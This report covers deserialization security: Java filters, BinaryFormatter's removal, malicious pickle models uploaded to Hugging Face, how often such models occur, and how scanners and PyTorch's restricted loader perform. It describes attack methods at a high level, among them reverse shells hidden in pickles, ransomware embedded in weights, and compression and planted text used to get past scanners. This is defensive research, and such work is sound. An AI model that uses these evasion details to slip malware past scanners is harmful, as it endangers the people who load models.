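| Switch off serialization or deserialization | 11 |
| Allowlist of permitted classes | 11 |
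| Denylist of forbidden classes | 10 |
| Extra checks in the serializable classes | 8 |
| Newer version of a library | 7 |
| Restricted access to a network port | 4 |
| Protocol switched off | 3 |
| None, because the vendor no longer supported the product | 3 |
| Changed configuration | 1 |

Only the first two repairs deal with gadgets that nobody has found yet. Upgrading a library removes one chain but leaves the application's weakness in place. The developers of Bamboo, Atlassian's tool for building software, repaired one deserialization flaw this way and soon had to repair a second, for which they added both an allowlist and a denylist. For 13 of the 58 flaws, the vendor did not change the code and only advised a workaround, such as blocking a port. If somebody installs the application on a new machine without repeating the workaround, that installation is unprotected.

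Java's maintainers built support for both allowlists and blocklists into the language. OpenJDK's *JEP 290* (2016), a design proposal from the project that develops Java, introduced serialization filters. Before Java creates each object, it passes the object's class to a filter, which accepts it, rejects it or makes no decision. Rejecting a class at this point prevents its special methods from running. A filter can also limit the size of the data and how deeply objects are nested. The feature came with Java 9, and Oracle added it to versions 6, 7 and 8 in January 2017.

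Filters addressed two of the objections that Terse Systems had raised against home-made allowlists in 2015. One was that a developer's own list does not cover deserialization hidden inside other people's libraries. An administrator can set one filter for everything that a Java process deserializes, without changing the application. The other objection was that an attacker can build deeply nested sets from classes that any allowlist would permit, and keep the server too busy to do useful work. Administrators can refuse such data by using the filter's limits on size and depth.

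A single filter for a whole process has to permit everything that any part of the process needs. A second proposal, JEP 415, changed this in Java 17, as Inside Java's *Serialization Filters* (2021) notes. An application can now supply code that picks a filter for each deserialization, so it can treat a network message more strictly than a file it wrote itself.

It is difficult to decide which classes the filter should allow, and JEP 290 explicitly leaves out any policy on this. Oracle's *Java Serialization Filters* notes that no filter is active until somebody configures one, and it gives rejecting a list of classes as a typical use. An administrator who follows that example ends up with a denylist again.

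Allowlists are safer but harder to write. Sayar and colleagues write that a filter blocks these attacks trivially in a laboratory, but they also examined ten vulnerable applications to see which classes each one needed to deserialize. In every case the code declared very general types, such as a list of objects of any kind, so an allowlist derived from the code would have had to permit every serializable class. The developers may know which classes the application uses, but they may have left the company, and someone has to update the list whenever the application changes.

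### Removing the deserializer

Microsoft went further and removed its deserializer, BinaryFormatter, which had been part of its .NET application platform since 2002. Microsoft left it out of the first version of .NET Core, the platform's successor, because of the known risks. Customers had no clear way to move to something safer and asked for it back, so Microsoft restored it in version 2.0. Microsoft then switched it off by default in one type of project after another. In .NET 9, released in November 2024, the functions still exist, but they always stop with an error.

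By then BinaryFormatter was, in Microsoft's words, "the cause of many security bugs". Even so, developers can install a separate, unsupported package that restores the old behaviour, and Microsoft did not change the older .NET Framework, which many companies still use. It also released a reader that decodes old files without BinaryFormatter. DevClass' *Microsoft makes breaking change in .NET 9 for security* says the need for such workarounds suggests that migration is difficult, and reports a fear that some developers will just install the unsupported package.

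The older .NET Framework remained a target. In July 2025 attackers used a deserialization flaw, CVE-2025-53770, to break into servers running SharePoint, document-sharing software for companies that runs on .NET Framework.

Java still has its original deserializer. JEP 154, a proposal to remove it dated 1 April 2012, was a joke, but plausible enough that people have cited it in earnest. When a user asked Java's developers in June 2025 to label it as a joke, the Oracle engineer Liang (2025) replied in *Explicitly mark JEP 154 / JDK-8046144 as April Fools joke* that they do plan to remove serialization, but that this depends on a replacement called Marshalling. Until Marshalling is ready, Liang wrote, they intend to make little more than the most critical fixes to the old system. Inside Java's *Serialization 2 0* (2025) presents the replacement as a simpler and safer model that can work with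 many file formats, and calls the existing feature "widely frowned upon". According to OpenJDK's *Release Note*, Java no longer rebuilds objects that it receives from LDAP directories, which organisations use to store user accounts, unless the application enables this.

Newer designs can also be unsafe. In December 2025 the developers of React, a popular library for building websites, disclosed a flaw in how its server software deserialized requests from browsers. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, allowed an attacker to run code on the server without logging in, and it received the maximum severity score of 10.

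## Malicious pickle models uploaded to Hugging Face

Researchers have found more than 200 malicious models on Hugging Face since 2022, most of them pickle files. Many appear to be tests by other researchers, and the main reports on pickle files name no victim.

### Warnings before the attacks

In March 2021, the security company Trail of Bits released fickling and published a warning about pickled models, *Never a dill moment* (2021). None of the machine-learning libraries it examined restricted which functions a pickle could call. To demonstrate the danger, the company added code to an existing PyTorch model. When someone loaded the model, the code listed the files in the current folder, which would often include private models and programs, and sent them to a remote server.

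Trail of Bits had contacted the maintainers of PyTorch and of PyTorch Hub, a collection of models, on 25 January. The maintainers replied two days later that they would consider adding more warnings. They checked submissions for quality and usefulness but did not vet publishers or audit the code carefully, and they said users had to make sure a model came from a trustworthy source. Python's developers had taken much the same position in 2003. That position was easier to defend for PyTorch Hub, where Zhao and colleagues counted only 52 models in July 2024, than for a site where anyone can upload.

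In December 2022, Wickens, Janus and Bonner of the security company HiddenLayer showed in *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* how to hide ransomware in the weights of a small image-recognition model, changing each number so slightly that the model should still work. Pickle instructions in the same file would reassemble the ransomware and run it when somebody loaded the model. Such demonstrations usually just open the calculator, but the researchers used real ransomware because they hoped it would make a stronger impression on people responsible for security.

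Readers asked whether attackers were already doing this. Two weeks later, HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) described three malicious pickles that had appeared in public repositories in January, July and November of that year. They were built to install Cobalt Strike, Mythic and Metasploit, which both professional testers and criminals use to control other people's computers. HiddenLayer doubted that the pickles were legitimate tests because the addresses they contacted had turned up in other malware, but it could not confirm that anyone had used them in an attack. One had the file name of a website icon, so it may not have been a model.

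HiddenLayer's next finds looked more like experiments. Its *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023) describes three PyTorch files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. Two of them opened a reverse shell, but only to the same computer or to an address on a private network. The third displayed a message saying the user's computer was compromised. None of the antivirus programs detected any of the three files.

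In late March 2023, the software company Splunk surveyed Hugging Face and found no strong evidence that anyone was exploiting shared models. PyTorch and other pickle files made up 83.5% of the total, according to Splunk's *Paws in the Pickle Jar*. Splunk estimated that fewer than 1% of files had risky imports, though the share in its own sample seems higher. It found 39 such imports in just over 800 files, which would be nearly 5% if each was in a different file. But risky imports are a poor sign of malice, because ordinary models use some of the same functions. Zhao and colleagues later found 3,775 uses of the most common one in models on the hub, and none was malicious.

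### JFrog's hundred models

The best-known report came in February 2024 from JFrog, which was scanning every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* counted about 100 models with harmful payloads, after removing false alarms. About 95% were PyTorch models and the rest used TensorFlow Keras, according to Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024). A news summary, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, adds that about half could hijack objects on the user's device, a rather vague category, and about 20% opened a reverse shell.

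One of the reverse shells was in a PyTorch model called goober2, uploaded by a new user named baller423. Loading the model would have given control of the machine to whoever ran a remote server. The model contained separate code for Windows and other systems. The server's address belonged to KREONET, a high-speed network for South Korean research institutions, which JFrog took as a possible sign that researchers were involved.

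After goober2 disappeared from the site, JFrog found the same code, with different server addresses, in models from a second account, star23. One model's page carried a warning not to download it. Zhao and colleagues later examined ten star23 models labelled "for research use", which contained addresses of servers in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. They suspected that the uploader was using intermediate servers to hide their real location, but a researcher testing with rented servers would leave similar traces.

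To find out what the uploader wanted, JFrog set up a decoy computer with fake passwords and the software a data scientist would normally have, and connected it to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, but nobody sent a command.

JFrog believes that star23 had victims, because users reported one of the models as dangerous and Hugging Face then blocked it. This is weak evidence, since a user could have discovered the danger by inspecting the file without loading it. JFrog gives no upload dates, so we don't know how long the models were available. At least one was still online when the report came out.

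### Two finds from 2025

In February 2025 ReversingLabs, which analyses malware, described two models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Both contained a reverse shell. ReversingLabs had reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. ReversingLabs does not say when they were uploaded.

These models were unlikely to infect anyone by accident. The uploader had compressed them with an unusual method, which probably helped them get past the scanner but also stopped PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them. A victim would have had to unpack the file first. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs, quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, thought they looked more like a proof of concept (a harmless or limited test of a method) than an active attack. Neither model imitated a well-known name. One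 was called ballr7, which recalls the "baller" models of the year before, though this could be a coincidence or a joke.

The security company Rapid7 found a case closer to ordinary crime that year. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files from a single Hugging Face account that ran system commands when loaded. The commands downloaded and started a second program, which in one case was stored in the same repository as the models. That program was a remote access trojan, which gives an intruder continuing control of a computer, and it was built with a tool called VShell. VShell was intended for security testers, but suspected Chinese state-sponsored groups have used it too. The attacker also hid the control server behind a relay service run by Cloudflare.

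Hugging Face was already showing a warning on the files when Rapid7 examined them. Rapid7 reports no upload dates, download figures or victims. Two of the files were 495 bytes and a third was about 1.5 kilobytes, far too small for a working model. The attacker may therefore have used Hugging Face mainly as free storage, on a site that companies trust, for an attack that began elsewhere.

### How many models are malicious

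Cases like these don't show how common malicious models are, because the people who found them chose the most interesting ones to write about. Three research teams have counted malicious models more systematically.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called MalHug and ran it on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracted suspicious code from model files without running it, traced what the code did with data, and compared it with known attack patterns. It identified 91 of 705,991 models as malicious, about one in 7,800, or one in 6,300 excluding the 133,058 empty repositories. The malicious models dated from March 2022 to June 2024; 76 used pickle or a related format, and 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

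The team also checked 176,386 datasets. Only 6,578 came with a loading script, and nine of those scripts were malicious. That is about one in 730, a much higher rate than among models. One of the nine stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, and another sent a list of running processes to a remote server.

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) loaded models and monitored their system calls, such as those that open a network connection or start another program. They found 14 malicious models among 12,973. Nine had the same backdoor, and the other five were trivial tests. The study concentrated on unsafe file formats, so its rate probably does not hold for the whole hub.

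The newest figures come from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026). Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, roughly as many as the hub gained in that time, and also ran the models and recorded their behaviour. They found 41 malicious models. By 19 August they had scanned 224,164 more and found another 105 that were malicious.

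JFrog did not publish the number of models it scanned, so its rate in the table is based on the 555,755 repositories that Casey and colleagues counted on Hugging Face in March 2024.

| Count | Models | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, early 2024 | about 556,000 | about 100 | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 0.013%, or 1 in 7,800 |
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 | 14 | 0.11%, or 1 in 930 |
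| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 0.039%, or 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 0.047%, or 1 in 2,100 |

The rate for 2026 is about three times the one Zhao and colleagues measured, but the two are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues examined what was still online in July 2024, while Ali and Case examined new uploads, usually within three weeks, before the hub or the uploader had much time to delete them. The same problem affects the upward trend in Zhao and colleagues' data, where the first half of 2024 had the most malicious uploads, because older malicious files had had up to two years to be deleted.

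When they were detected, 35 of the 41 malicious models from spring 2026 had never been downloaded, and the other six had 424 downloads between them. By comparison, Kellas and colleagues found in 2025 that people downloaded popular models available only as pickle more than 400 million times a month. Measured by downloads instead of files, the malicious share would be closer to one in a million.

Ali and Case also scanned 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other hubs, and found nothing malicious. They would have expected about 16 malicious models at Hugging Face's rate, so people who upload them seem to prefer Hugging Face, the largest hub.

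### Researchers or attackers

Most of the companies that reported these uploads sell security products, so they benefit when the threat looks serious. Even so, JFrog acknowledges that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face are attempts to get code to run by researchers or bug bounty hunters, who are rewarded for reporting security flaws. At least one bug bounty programme, Huntr, specialises in AI software. JFrog's acknowledgement is hard to reconcile with the same report's claim that all of its roughly 100 models contained real, harmful payloads.

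Ali and Case's list of 41 models supports the view that researchers upload most of them. Thirty-one of the repository names include "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), which an attacker trying to fool anyone would be unlikely to choose. Four accounts uploaded 22 of the models, often in series that tried one function after another against the same scanner.

Ali and Case classed only two of the 41, and two of the later 105, as real malware:

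| What the model was presented as | What it did when loaded | When Ali and Case found it | Downloads by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of the language model Qwen2 | Opened a reverse shell | After three days | 108 |
| A small add-on for adapting an existing model | Collected details of the machine and sent them out | After three days | 0 |
| A version of the language model MiniLM | Started command shells | Within one hour | 126 |
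| A version of the language model Llama | Read the user's command history and opened a reverse shell | After three hours | Not given |

That makes the rate of real malware about one in 50,000 in the first scan and one in 110,000 in the second. Even these cases are not completely certain, because Ali and Case judged them by their behaviour, and a careless tester can produce the same behaviour as a criminal. The fake Qwen2 model came from an account called LQCTestingSpace, and the add-on had "test" in its name.

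The uploader's motive may make little difference to someone who loads such a file, because a working reverse shell gives a stranger control either way. JFrog therefore argues that researchers should never publish working exploits, and that whoever made the "baller" models broke this rule by having them connect to a real address. A test that opens the calculator or prints a line of text does no comparable harm, and counting it as an attack inflates the figures.

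Security companies add to the confusion by uploading their own models. JFrog put a model on Hugging Face to show that it could get past the hub's scanner. Zhao and colleagues used another model from the same account to illustrate how their detector analyzes a suspicious file. They also counted some proofs of concept among their 91 malicious models.

The collections that researchers use to test scanners also include files that do no harm. Ali and Case ran the 84 files that Kellas and colleagues had collected as malicious and found that 28 did no harm. One contained no payload, four failed before they could do anything, and 23 ran without malicious effects, including 16 that only printed text. A scanner that flags all 84 files, including these 28, gets a perfect score.

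### What the counts miss

A scan misses any model removed before it starts. JFrog found goober2 because it was checking new uploads several times a day. Zhao and colleagues also had to leave out about 55,000 models with restricted access, and outsiders can't scan a company's private repositories or the files that people send each other directly. An attacker with a particular target might prefer private repositories or direct transfers, because security companies can inspect public uploads.

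Detectors also miss some of the malicious files they do examine. To estimate how many, Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models and manually checked everything they flagged. Eight of the flagged models were malicious, and Ali and Case's own system had caught five of them. The other scanners also raised 557 false alarms. If the system missed the same proportion overall, the true number of malicious models for spring 2026 would be about 66 instead of 41. Systems that run the model can also miss payloads that activate only on a certain date, on a certain input, or on Windows.

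Victims are harder to count than malicious files because many users would never notice an attack, and a company that does notice one has little reason to announce it. Download figures do not show the number of victims either. The fake MiniLM model had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, which is suspiciously fast for an unknown model. Some of those downloads were probably made automatically by scanners or by services that copy the whole hub, as Ant Group's did.

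Malicious models can stay online long after someone has found them. Hugging Face marks suspicious pickles as unsafe but generally still lets people download them. In September 2026, 29 of the 41 models from that spring were still available. One was the add-on that sends out details of the user's machine. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged it, and Ali and Case had reported it.

The documented pickle uploads mostly came from unknown accounts, and few people downloaded them. A malicious update to a popular model would be far more dangerous, and attackers have had chances to make one. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in December 2023 the company Lasso Security found exposed access tokens for more than 600 Hugging Face accounts, including those of Google, Meta and Microsoft.

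## Scanning uploaded models for malicious code

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for dangerous content without loading the model. The scanners catch most crude attacks that use pickle, but malicious models are so rare that nearly all the files they flag are harmless.

### What happens to an upload

A scan starts each time someone adds or changes a file and can take a few minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, checks files of every kind for malware. A second tool, picklescan, which JFrog (2025) describes as a joint project of Hugging Face and Microsoft, extracts the names of the callables that a pickle file imports. The hub displays these names beside the file and highlights any suspicious ones. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a "best-effort" basis and says that users must check for themselves whether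 a file is safe.

Other companies have since added their own checks, including Protect AI in October 2024 and JFrog in March 2025. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has extended the program to detect deserialization risks in common model files. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would also appear on the hub, with a link to the full public report.

Protect AI and JFrog disagree about what deserves a warning. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* says the company's scanner flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever the intent, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog's scanner analyses what the code would do, since code inside model weights "is not always malicious", as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* puts it. By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.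 The flagged models amount to about 3.7% of the repositories, a far higher share than researchers have found to be malicious, so most of the flagged models must have been harmless.

Hugging Face labels pickle files on its hub "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". When the scanners disagree, the hub shows the most severe verdict, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). If a file has no label, its scan may be pending or may have failed. A single unsafe file puts a warning on the whole repository, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file.

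Owners do not always follow this advice. In the Hugging Face forum thread *About unsafe file on hugging face*, Harsh12 asked whether an "unsafe" label on a 485-megabyte pickle could get their account closed. Another user answered that the label was only a warning. Harsh12 was reluctant to remove the file because the app that used it would stop working.

Digregorio and colleagues tested the labels by uploading eleven files, with Hugging Face's permission. Seven opened a command shell when loaded, and four were harmless. The hub labelled four of the seven malicious files "unsafe" and two "safe", and it never finished scanning the seventh. It also labelled two of the harmless files "unsafe". The two malicious files marked "safe" were in a format that none of the scanners supported, so the label meant only that no scanner had flagged them. Such a label can mislead people because they trust the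 scans. In a small survey by the same team, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub that scans its files.

### How a scanner judges a pickle file

Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling are free tools that check a pickle file mainly by comparing the names of the callables it imports with a denylist, an allowlist, or both.

Picklescan uses both. It reads the file's instructions without running them, collects the imported names and looks each one up. In an example on its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, a demonstration model called "totally-harmless-model" imports `eval`, a Python function that runs text as a program (PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*). Picklescan reports one "dangerous global", a global being anything a pickle can import by name. It can also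 flag a callable just because it is unknown.

ModelScan, made by Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist. According to its page on PyPI, it reads a file one byte at a time, as if it were text, and looks for signatures of unsafe code. Protect AI calls it the first scanner to support several model formats, including Keras HDF5 and TensorFlow SavedModel.

Fickling, from Trail of Bits, translates a pickle into readable Python. According to its PyPI page, it processes the pickle's instructions symbolically, recording each call instead of making it, so malicious code cannot run during the inspection. For machine learning files, it checks the imports against an allowlist and blocks any file that imports anything else.

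Trail of Bits built this allowlist from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories. The company included a callable only if a file could not use it to run code, read or change parts of an object, fetch other Python objects, or start another round of deserialization. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that Fickling caught every malicious file in a test and correctly passed 99% of the safe ones. The safe files and those used to build the allowlist all came from public Hugging Face repositories, so Fickling may raise more false alarms on unusual models.

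Scanners of this kind have two structural weaknesses. A denylist cannot include every dangerous callable, because any Python library on the user's machine may contain one. Java's denylists had the same problem. A scanner may also read a file differently from the loader and so miss instructions that the loader will execute.

Judging files by the names of the callables they import also causes false alarms, because harmless and malicious files can import the same one. The usual example is `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches a part of an object by name. Models in the YOLO family, which find objects in images, use it during loading to fetch one of their own functions, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous one. JFrog found a harmless test file named "THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP" (FP stands for false positive), which the hub had marked unsafe because of `getattr`.

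JFrog then analysed all the models that pickle scanning had marked unsafe on Hugging Face and reported that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog had a reason to make existing scanners look bad, because it published this figure while announcing its own scanner, which it said would remove those false alarms. But independent researchers have since found much the same. In the test by Digregorio and colleagues, JFrog's scanner also raised false alarms, marking two harmless Keras files unsafe.

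### Testing the scanners

In October 2026 Qin and colleagues compared the three tools with a new scanner of their own, called DITTO. They started with the hub's labels. In popular repositories created in the year to June 2026, 8,859 files had a valid result from the hub's pickle scan:

| Label on the hub | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

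Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. The researchers don't report a similar check of the other labelled files, so we don't know whether the hub missed anything. The "caution" label is also a problem because it covers a third of the files and few users could work out what to do about it.

The team also inspected the 685 pickle files for which the hub had no valid result, and found nothing malicious in them either. This gave them 706 harmless files to test the scanners on. Picklescan falsely flagged 177 of them (25.1%).

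For a fuller test, they built PickleBench, a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious models. The 706 files make up most of the benign models. Nine of the malicious models are attacks that the team built to test gaps in existing scanners. The other 83 come from the collection that Kellas and colleagues used to test PickleBall, their restricted loader.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged | Seconds per file |
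|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 |
| Picklescan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 |
| Fickling, default allowlist | 1,039 (98.9%) | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0% | 0.7% | 4.21 |

The error rates count only the files that each scanner could scan, which makes the older tools look more accurate than they are. None of the three could scan seven of the malicious files, so picklescan's 0% means only that it caught every malicious file it could scan. ModelScan has the fewest false alarms, but it failed to scan a fifth of the benchmark and labeled seven malicious files as safe.

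Fickling's result conflicts sharply with the 99% that Trail of Bits reported because of the allowlist used. Qin and colleagues ran Fickling with its default list, which permits only a few basic Python types, but nearly every real model also needs callables from machine-learning libraries. The 99.5% therefore applies to the default list, not to the one Trail of Bits recommends for AI models.

### How DITTO follows a file

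DITTO considers what a file does with a callable as well as the callable's name. It works in four steps:

1. DITTO opens the file with the loader the user would normally use, such as PyTorch's, and takes over just before the pickle machine starts. This gives it the same instructions that the loader would have carried out.
2. It runs the instructions on an imitation of the pickle machine. Routine instructions work as usual. For a risky import, call or change to an object, DITTO only creates a placeholder, which records the operation and the values that went into it.
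3. It discards steps that involve only callables on PyTorch's own allowlist. It keeps the rest, along with any earlier steps on which they depend.
4. A language model receives the remaining steps and decides whether they rebuild a model or do something else. It also gives its reasons, so that a person can check them.

The allowlist in the third step only determines which callables need a closer look. A callable missing from the list may still be harmless.

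In one malicious model from Hugging Face, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept two, the import of `eval` and a call that passed it a string of code. For a YOLO model, the steps showed `getattr` fetching an ordinary part of the neural network, with no sign of access to files, the internet or the operating system. DITTO cleared that model, which all three older scanners had flagged.

Discarding the routine steps cut the text for the language model by 89% on average, from about 255,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 28,000. When Qin and colleagues kept those steps in, false alarms rose from 7 to 50, and DITTO could not finish eight of the files.

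The team ran the full test three times. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files each time and raised 20 false alarms in total, or about seven per run. In seven of the false alarms, the language model's verdict contradicted its reasoning. In the other 13, the model had too little information to establish that the file was harmless, so it labeled it malicious.

DITTO's results depend a good deal on the language model it uses, which by default was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes. With GPT-4.1 nano, it raised three false alarms and missed 24 malicious files.

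Those 24 were plain proofs of concept that, for example, printed a message, so passing them may not have been a mistake. Ali and Case found that a third of the files in the collection that supplied most of PickleBench's malicious files do no harm. Qin and colleagues removed only one file from that collection as benign. More than a quarter of the attacks that DITTO caught may therefore have been harmless tests, though a user would probably still want to know about them.

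A sample of 92 is also too small to show that DITTO misses nothing. Even if these files were a random sample of all attacks, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of 3%. Future attackers will know how DITTO works and could put text in a file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, and DITTO still caught the file, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

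DITTO takes about 20 times as long as picklescan, and the language model accounts for nearly all of that time. That still seems practical for a hub. At 4.2 seconds per file, one laptop connected to a hosted language model could check all 9,544 pickle files in the team's survey in about 11 hours.

### Why most alarms are false

A scanner that never misses an attack can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because there are so many more harmless files than malicious ones. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 pickle files are malicious and that a scanner catches all 10. The number of false alarms depends on what share of the other 9,990 files it flags:

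| False-alarm rate | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1% (picklescan on the 706 files) | 10 | about 2,500 | 0.4% |
| 0.7% (DITTO) | 10 | about 70 | 12.5% |

Checking every flag by hand would mean reading about 2,500 files in the first case and 80 in the second. Reading 80 files is manageable, even though seven out of eight flags are still wrong. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, the same as the share of malicious files.

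Ten in 10,000 is realistic for new uploads, though a little high, since Ali and Case found eight when they checked four other scanners. That check also produced 557 false alarms, so only about 1.4% of flags were correct. Malicious files are probably much rarer in popular repositories, which would help explain why all 21 "unsafe" labels there were wrong. If only 2 files in 10,000 were malicious, less than 3% of even DITTO's flags would be correct.

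Frequent false alarms lead people to ignore the labels. In March 2025 JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious" on Hugging Face, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and argued that users had stopped paying attention to the label. False alarms also affect publishers. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, someone asks how to contest an "unsafe" warning on a model that CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, published for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities.

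### The case for scanning

Digregorio and colleagues recommend treating scanners only as a first line of defence. Scanners are still useful, because many of the malicious pickles found so far call well-known functions that any denylist contains. In PickleBench, picklescan flagged every malicious file that it could open.

A flag can be useful even when it is probably a false alarm. In the example above, a file that picklescan flags is four times as likely to be malicious as a file picked at random, and the roughly 7,500 unflagged files are all safe. A user who can choose between several similar models loses little by avoiding the flagged ones. Someone who needs one particular model doesn't have that choice, and flags are less useful if the scanner misses some attacks.

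Using several scanners can catch malicious files that a single scanner would miss. Protect AI's scanner alone caught one of the seven malicious files that Digregorio and colleagues uploaded, and the hub labelled that file "unsafe" because it shows the most severe verdict from any scanner. For the same reason, the hub also passes on every scanner's false alarms.

Scanning on the hub also does not require users to install a tool, update a library or know what pickle is. It covers old files that nobody will convert to a safer format. Digregorio and colleagues examined five model hubs and found that only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads.

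Scans by outsiders also lead to takedowns. After ReversingLabs reported the two models in 2025, Hugging Face removed them and changes to picklescan followed, according to CyberScoop. By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories in which outside researchers had found malicious GGUF models, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But a takedown does not remove copies people have already downloaded, and a warning on a web page does not stop a loader from running the file.

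## Restricted loading in PyTorch and Keras

A restricted loader still reads the same executable files but blocks any callable outside an allowlist, so a malicious file normally stops with an error instead of running. Users do not have to interpret a warning label. However, many harmless models also need callables that are not on the list, and developers whose models stop loading tend to switch the protection off.

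### NumPy's change of default

NumPy, the library that most scientific Python software uses for arrays of numbers, had a simpler version of this problem. It stores ordinary numbers as raw data, but an array can also contain arbitrary Python objects, which NumPy saves with pickle. Until 2019, its loading function unpickled these objects by default. This behavior was listed in the CVE catalogue as a security flaw in January 2019. OSV's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019) notes that third parties disputed the entry because there can be good reasons to load pickled objects from a trusted source.

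Since version 1.16.3, released in April 2019, NumPy's `numpy.load` function has refused pickled arrays unless the programmer explicitly permits them. NumPy's release notes call the change "backwards incompatible", while Harris lists it as a bug fix in *NumPy 1.16.3 release*.

The change probably caused most users little trouble, since arrays of plain numbers never needed pickle. PyTorch's developers could not do the same, because PyTorch uses pickle even for files that contain only tensors. A loader that refused all pickles would have been useless.

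### How PyTorch's weights-only loader works

In 2022, PyTorch's developers added a restricted loader to version 1.13 as an option called `weights_only`. Its unpickler looks up each name from the file in a fixed list, rather than importing it directly, and stops with an error if the name is missing. According to *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's announcement on PyTorch's developer forum, the list covers what a program needs to rebuild a state dict, a dictionary that maps each tensor's name to its contents. A program that already has the code for the model's architecture needs only the state dict to load the model.

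The option was off by default for more than two years, so it protected only programmers who knew about it. From version 2.4, PyTorch displayed a warning when a program relied on the old default. The warning also reached people who could do little about it. A user of the translation program LibreTranslate reports in *Warning*, a thread on its forum, that the message appeared in the log at every translation. The call that triggered it was in Stanza, a language library that LibreTranslate uses.

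The developers switched the option on by default in version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) released on 29 January 2025. Kellas and colleagues give the date as November 2024, when the change reached the nightly test builds. To show the danger, mikaylagawarecki cites an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who sabotaged the training of large models, partly by hiding malicious code in checkpoints, the files that save a model's progress during training. Van Rossum's rule that pickles from a trusted source are fine would not have helped, because these files came from inside the company.

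The announcement told programmers what to expect:

| What the file contains | What happens under the new default |
|---|---|
| A state dict of ordinary tensors | It loads as before |
| A whole model saved as a Python object | It fails, and the programmer has to switch the protection off to load it |
| NumPy arrays, special kinds of tensor or other objects | It fails until the programmer adds the missing callables to the allowlist |

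In the last case, the error message should explain what to add. But as Kellas and colleagues point out, users have to work out for themselves which callables are safe to allow. Someone who only wants to open a model will probably follow the error message's instructions.

### What the default broke

To find out how many models the loader refuses, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle. They used Fickling to list the callables in each file and compared these with PyTorch's default allowlist. This worked for 1,426 repositories, and in 219 of them (15.4%) at least one model needed a callable that the loader refuses. Those 219 were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month, up to a fifth of all downloads of popular pickle-only repositories.

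Only 36 missing callables caused all these refusals, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. Adding them all to the list could be risky, because some callables that harmless models use are dangerous. The YOLO image models, for instance, use `getattr`, which also causes many false alarms in scanners.

Kellas and colleagues also tried to load 252 harmless models made with 16 libraries. PyTorch's loader opened every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four. The maintainers of those four therefore had a strong reason to turn off the new default.

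One of the four is flair, a library for analysing text. Its model for finding names of people and places in English has had more than a million downloads. Users who follow the model's instructions load it with flair's own function, which switches off PyTorch's protection. They therefore don't get the safer default even if they upgrade PyTorch, and nothing in their own code shows this. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review its operations by hand and then read flair's source code, which few users would do.

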